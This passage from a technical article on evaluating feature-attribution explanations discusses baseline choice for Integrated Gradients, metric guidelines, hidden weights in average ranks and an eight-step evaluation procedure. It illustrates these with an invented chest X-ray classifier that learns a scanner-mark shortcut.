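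Sharing the selected baselines with the metrics may have given some explanation methods an advantage, as it did for Shapley values in the tests by Blücher and colleagues. In *DocXEval*, the four methods with the best average ranks for faithfulness were occlusion, raw attention, feature ablation (which removes one group of features at a time) and Integrated Gradients. Three of these use the same baseline as the metrics. But sharing can't fully explain the ranks, because raw attention came second without using any baseline, and LIME and KernelSHAP missed the top four despite sharing the metrics' baseline. Keeping the explanations fixed and changing only the metrics' baseline would show how much sharing a baseline helped.

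### Searching for an undecided input

In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) look for a baseline that is neutral to the model. For a two-class model, they want a baseline that gets a probability of one half for each class, resembles the training data, and is as close as possible to the input being explained.

The search for a baseline starts from an example and checks which class the model predicts. It then moves the example towards a randomly drawn training example of the other class, with larger steps when the model is more certain, until the predicted probability reaches one half. The user runs the search many times and picks the resulting baseline closest to the input being explained. Closeness matters because Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, and a long line may cross the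 decision boundary several times and pick up gradients that have little to do with that input.

This baseline assumes the question is why the model predicted this class instead of being undecided. That could suit a refused applicant who wants to know what was missing for approval. It wouldn't suit a climate scientist asking why 2022 was warmer than the late nineteenth century, because the late nineteenth century isn't an undecided case. It also wouldn't suit a developer who wants to know what one object in a photograph contributes, since the closest undecided photograph may differ in many other ways.

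Which undecided input is closest also depends on the units. Suppose the earlier linear model, $s(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$, changes its decision at a score of 4. For the input $(6, 1)$, which scores 9, the closest undecided input is $(5.5, -0.5)$, and Integrated Gradients attributes 0.5 to feature 1 and 4.5 to feature 2. If feature 2 is recorded in tenths instead, its value becomes 10 and its weight 0.3. The model makes the same predictions, but the closest undecided input is now about $(1.4, 8.6)$, and the order of the attributions reverses, with about 4.6 for feature 1 and 0.4 for feature 2.

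Morasso and colleagues count it in favour of their baseline that all the attributions came out positive in their experiments, while other baselines gave a mixture of signs. In a linear model this follows from the geometry. If the score is $m$ points above the decision threshold and the weights are $w$, the closest undecided input gives

$$\phi_i = m\,\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2},$$

which can't be negative for an input above the threshold. The formula also gives every such input the same ranking of features, whatever its values. A feature that counted against the prediction would never show up as doing so. Positive attributions are therefore no evidence that the explanation is faithful. The experiments covered only Integrated Gradients and synthetic data, as Morasso and colleagues acknowledge.

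### What general guides recommend

Broader guides cover metrics in more detail than baselines. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a software library of evaluation metrics, advise users to read the paper that introduced a metric and to investigate how its settings affect the results. The settings that usually matter most include how the metric alters inputs, whether it rescales attributions and whether it keeps their signs. Users should also score a random explanation as a control and never rely on a single metric. The library's version of a metric may differ from the original, partly because some papers omit the formula or the settings, so an evaluator should record the code version as well as the metric's name.

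Quantus also recommends checking that the model is well trained, because a badly behaved model will have useless explanations. This is sensible when testing a new explanation method, since odd results could otherwise come from the model rather than the method. It is poor advice for debugging, where the developer needs faithful explanations of a badly behaved model.

A 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, tried to match evaluation criteria to uses. *Explainability in Focus*, the seminar's report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, says evaluators should check that an explanation is technically correct before they test it on people. For improving a model, the participants prioritised whether the model gets better over whether users are satisfied. For auditing, they wanted explanations to be faithful, stable and cover many cases, and they wanted auditors to understand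 the system. They also listed auditors' self-reported trust, which is a doubtful criterion because an auditor who discovers discrimination ought to trust the system less. The seminar produced no rule for choosing a reference baseline.

In the widest survey, *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. They advise practitioners to start with the type of explanation, decide which qualities matter most, and then compare the metrics that remain. When in doubt, they consider fidelity (their term for faithfulness) the most important quality for trustworthiness. But 18 of the 41 groups measure fidelity directly and three more do so partly, so this advice still leaves many metrics to choose from. They recommend using several complementary metrics with different reasonable settings, and say comprehensive selection guidelines are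 an open research topic.

### The weights inside an average rank

Evaluators who use several metrics need a way to combine the scores. Dembinsky and colleagues found proposals to rescale each score by its theoretical limits or compare it with the scores of random and perfect explanations, and then take a weighted sum or harmonic mean. They report no consensus on any of these methods. Many benchmarks average ranks instead, which avoids differences in scale.

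An average rank looks neutral because nobody has to state any weights, but it gives every entry in the average the same weight:

$$\bar r(m) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\, r_j(m), \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{J},$$

where $r_j(m)$ is the rank of method $m$ on entry $j$. Whoever decides what counts as a separate entry thereby decides the weights. *DocXEval* has three datasets for sorting pages, four for labelling entries and one for answering questions, with four models on each. In an average over all 32 combinations, labelling gets half the weight and question answering an eighth. A company that only wants to ask questions about documents would need different weights or, better, the separate rankings for each task, which Saifullah and colleagues also provide.

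Three of the faithfulness metrics in *DocXEval* are based on only two separate measurements. The area over the perturbation curve is the average fall in the model's output when the most important features are removed first. The benchmark's version of sufficiency adds features back in order of importance. This produces the same altered documents as removing the least important features first, so sufficiency is the average fall for that order. The area between the perturbation curves is the difference between these two averages. An average over all three metrics therefore treats two measurements as three, and some of the strong agreement among the metrics comes from how they are calculated.

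Equal weights can be reasonable when an evaluator has no grounds for others, but they still need a defence. For example, an evaluator who weights four removal metrics and one sufficiency metric equally gives 80% of the weight to the claim that the output depends on the named features.

### A procedure in eight steps

The procedure below combines the guidance above with the evidence on how metrics and baselines behave. No single source sets it out, and it is untested as a whole.

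1. **State the decision and the claim.** Write down what somebody will decide with the explanation and what they will take it to mean. Without a claim, nobody can say whether a metric is suitable. Evaluators can go wrong here by guessing what readers think, so they should ask some of them. If readers take the explanation in two ways, the evaluators need to reword it or test both claims.

2. **Pick metrics that test the claim.** Specify the altered inputs, what counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results, then try the metric on a toy model whose outputs are all known. This catches metrics that test something else under a familiar name. A metric can still fail on the real model if features substitute for one another in ways the toy model doesn't include.

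3. **Keep only baselines that express the right contrast.** A baseline can be technically excellent and answer the wrong question, as an undecided input would for the climate scientist. Sometimes no suitable replacement exists, and the evaluators then have to change the question or compare real, unedited examples.

4. **Test those baselines before scoring any explanation method.** Measure separately how much information each one removes and how far it takes inputs from the training data, because a single measure of damage mixes the two. Testing at this stage also means that nobody can favour a baseline for the ranking it gives. There may be no candidate that passes both tests, since Picard and colleagues found a trade-off between them on photographs. A baseline that passes on average may also fail on some kinds of input.

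5. **Add random explanations and a planted truth.** Random explanations expose a metric that rewards almost anything. A planted truth is a feature that the evaluators have made the model depend on, and it exposes a metric that misses what it should find. They must first confirm that the model really uses the planted feature. Planted features are often more conspicuous than real ones, so a metric may pass this test and still miss subtler dependence.

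6. **Fix the remaining choices in advance.** Record the methods, metrics, baselines, settings, data and the smallest difference that will count, so that nobody can choose the settings that flatter a favourite. Unexpected defects will still turn up, as when monotonicity gave a zero most of the time in *DocXEval*. The evaluators should then explain the change and publish the results from before and after it.

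7. **Report the results under every remaining choice.** Rank one method above another only if it does better under all of them, by more than sampling noise. Otherwise, call their order undetermined. The danger is that somebody can make any comparison undetermined by adding an odd baseline, which is why a baseline has to pass steps 3 and 4 first. If metrics for different qualities disagree, the evaluators should follow the template in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which asks authors to state which quality takes priority in the intended setting and why.

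8. **Check with users on the task.** A faithful explanation may be too complicated to use or irrelevant to the decision. A small study can miss a real benefit, though, and users can also do better with an explanation that is false, so success at this step can't make up for failure at an earlier one.

### One X-ray classifier and two audiences

An invented case shows how the steps work. A classifier estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Portable scanners print a small mark in the corner of the image, and the hospitals that supplied the training data used these scanners for patients too ill to leave their beds. The mark therefore often appeared with pneumonia. Developers want to know whether the classifier uses the mark as a shortcut. Radiologists will see explanations when the classifier flags a patient.

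Suppose interviews show that radiologists read a highlighted area as the finding that led the classifier to its answer, and that they expect the area to justify the flag by itself. The two audiences then need different specifications:

| | Developers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to remove scanner marks from the training images and retrain | Whether to accept the flag for this patient |
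| Claim to test | The flag depends on the highlighted patches outside the body | The highlighted area is enough to produce the flag |
| X-rays to use | Healthy patients whom the classifier flagged and whose X-rays carry the mark | All kinds of patients whom the classifier flagged |
| Altered input $x'$ | The same X-ray with the top-ranked patches outside the body replaced | The same X-ray with everything except the highlighted area replaced |
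| Assessment | $s(x) - s(x')$ | $s(x') - s(x)$ |
| Summary over patients | Mean | Share of patients for whom the probability stays high enough for a flag |
| Contrast | An X-ray without the mark | A healthy chest |

The developers' metric is a form of comprehensiveness, and the radiologists' is a form of sufficiency. The summaries differ because developers look for a pattern across many images, while a radiologist relies on one explanation at a time.

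The developers' choice of X-rays matters because either the mark or the disease can be enough to produce a high probability. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 if the X-ray contains a cloudy area in the lung, the mark or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. Removing the mark from the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia leaves the probability at 0.9, so an explanation that names the mark would score zero. In a healthy patient, removing the mark lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so the same explanation would score 0.8.

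For that healthy patient, an explanation that highlights a piece of normal lung would score badly on the radiologists' metric, because the probability falls to 0.1 when only that piece remains. One that highlights the mark would score well and give the radiologist good reason to reject the flag. But for a patient with both pneumonia and the mark, highlighting the cloudy area gets a perfect score even though the mark would have produced the flag anyway. If radiologists also take the highlight to mean that nothing outside the lungs could have caused the flag, the evaluators must test that claim.

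### Choosing baselines for the X-rays

The contrasts rule out different baselines for each audience. Radiologists need a comparison with a healthy chest, so grey rectangles are unsuitable, but a generator that fills gaps with realistic healthy tissue may work well. A generator trained on the hospitals' own X-rays is risky for developers, because it might redraw the mark if the rest of the image shows signs of a portable scanner.

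The developers test six candidates before they look at any explanations. To measure removal, they train a separate program to look at only the replaced corner and tell whether the mark was there originally. Half of the test images had the mark, so a program that can't tell will be right 50% of the time. To measure confusion, they use each candidate to replace a plain patch outside the body, where it has nothing to remove, and record how much the pneumonia probability changes. They decide in advance to reject any candidate with more than 55% on the first test or a change above 0.05 on the second. The invented results are:

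| Replacement | Program's accuracy in detecting the original mark | Average change from replacing a plain patch | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50% | 0.30 | No |
| Blur | 85% | 0.01 | No |
| Generated infill | 80% | 0.00 | No |
| 1. Average grey of the border in all X-rays | 50% | 0.03 | Yes |
| 2. Surrounding pixels extended inwards | 52% | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3. Same corner of an unmarked X-ray | 50% | 0.02 | Yes |

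Blacking out the mark removes it but disturbs the classifier. Blurring it leaves a recognisable smudge. *IBO* (2024), which deals with microscope images of tissue, also criticises blurring for obscuring information without eliminating it. A rule that kept the least disruptive replacement would choose generated infill, which disturbs the classifier least partly because it often redraws the mark.

A replacement that passes the plain-patch test might still disrupt the classifier elsewhere. The developers could therefore also measure how far each altered X-ray is from its nearest training example in the network's internal representation, as Picard and colleagues did with photographs.

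Next, the developers paste the mark onto healthy, unmarked X-rays and confirm that the probability rises, so they know what caused the flag in these images. They check that their metric scores an explanation naming the mark higher than one naming another patch, and higher than explanations that pick patches at random. Then they write down their remaining choices and run the comparison.

### Reading the results

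Three explanation methods get these ranks from the developers' metric:

| Method | Baseline 1 | Baseline 2 | Baseline 3 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |

If the gaps are larger than sampling noise, the developers should report that A came first and that the order of B and C is undetermined. A's mean rank is 1 with any weights, but the order of B and C depends on how the baselines are weighted. If baseline 2 has weight $w$ and the other two share the rest, B's mean rank is $2 + w$ and C's is $3 - w$, so B is ahead only if $w$ is less than a half. Equal weights put B ahead, but they set $w$ to a third only because three baselines passed the tests.

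Adding a few baselines or methods could reverse the order of B and C, even if the developers didn't intend it. If they had included two more ways of extending the surrounding pixels, both giving the same ranks as baseline 2, the mean ranks would be 2.6 for B and 2.4 for C. Adding methods can have the same effect. Suppose they had kept the original three baselines but also tested two poor methods, D and E, which took the last two places under baselines 1 and 3 but landed between C and B under baseline 2. B would drop to fifth under baseline 2 and its mean rank would rise to 3, while C's would stay at 2.67, even though B and C themselves had not changed.

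B and C may differ in quality even though their order is undetermined. B might be far ahead of C under two baselines and slightly behind under the other, so the developers should publish the scores as well as the ranks. If A is too slow for daily use, they can choose between B and C by speed. They could also look for a reason to prefer one baseline. For example, if they plan to retrain on images with the marks painted over in the average grey, baseline 1 would match that change, and B would be the better choice for that purpose.

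The result in favor of A applies only to the developers' claim. A method that is good at finding marks in the border may be poor at finding the part of a lung that is enough to trigger a flag, so the radiologists need their own comparison with their own baselines.

The last step is to test the explanations with the people who will use them. The developers could work on several copies of the classifier, some with a planted shortcut and some without. Comparing developers who have A's explanations with developers who have none would show whether the explanations help them find shortcuts. The copies without a planted shortcut would show whether developers report shortcuts that aren't there.

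Stumpf and colleagues sketch a study in which medical experts correct a tumour classifier's answers on 20 images, about three of which it gets wrong. They keep the errors few so that participants don't lose trust in the system, and include a group that sees no explanations. With only three errors, each participant can catch only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of them, so such a study needs many participants.

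A version for the chest X-rays should include some flags based on the scanner mark and some based on the lungs. Good explanations would help radiologists reject the first kind without rejecting the second. If radiologists still accept flags based on the mark, the presentation may be at fault. They may not realise that a highlighted corner contains a scanner mark, and a short label saying so might help more than a different explanation method.
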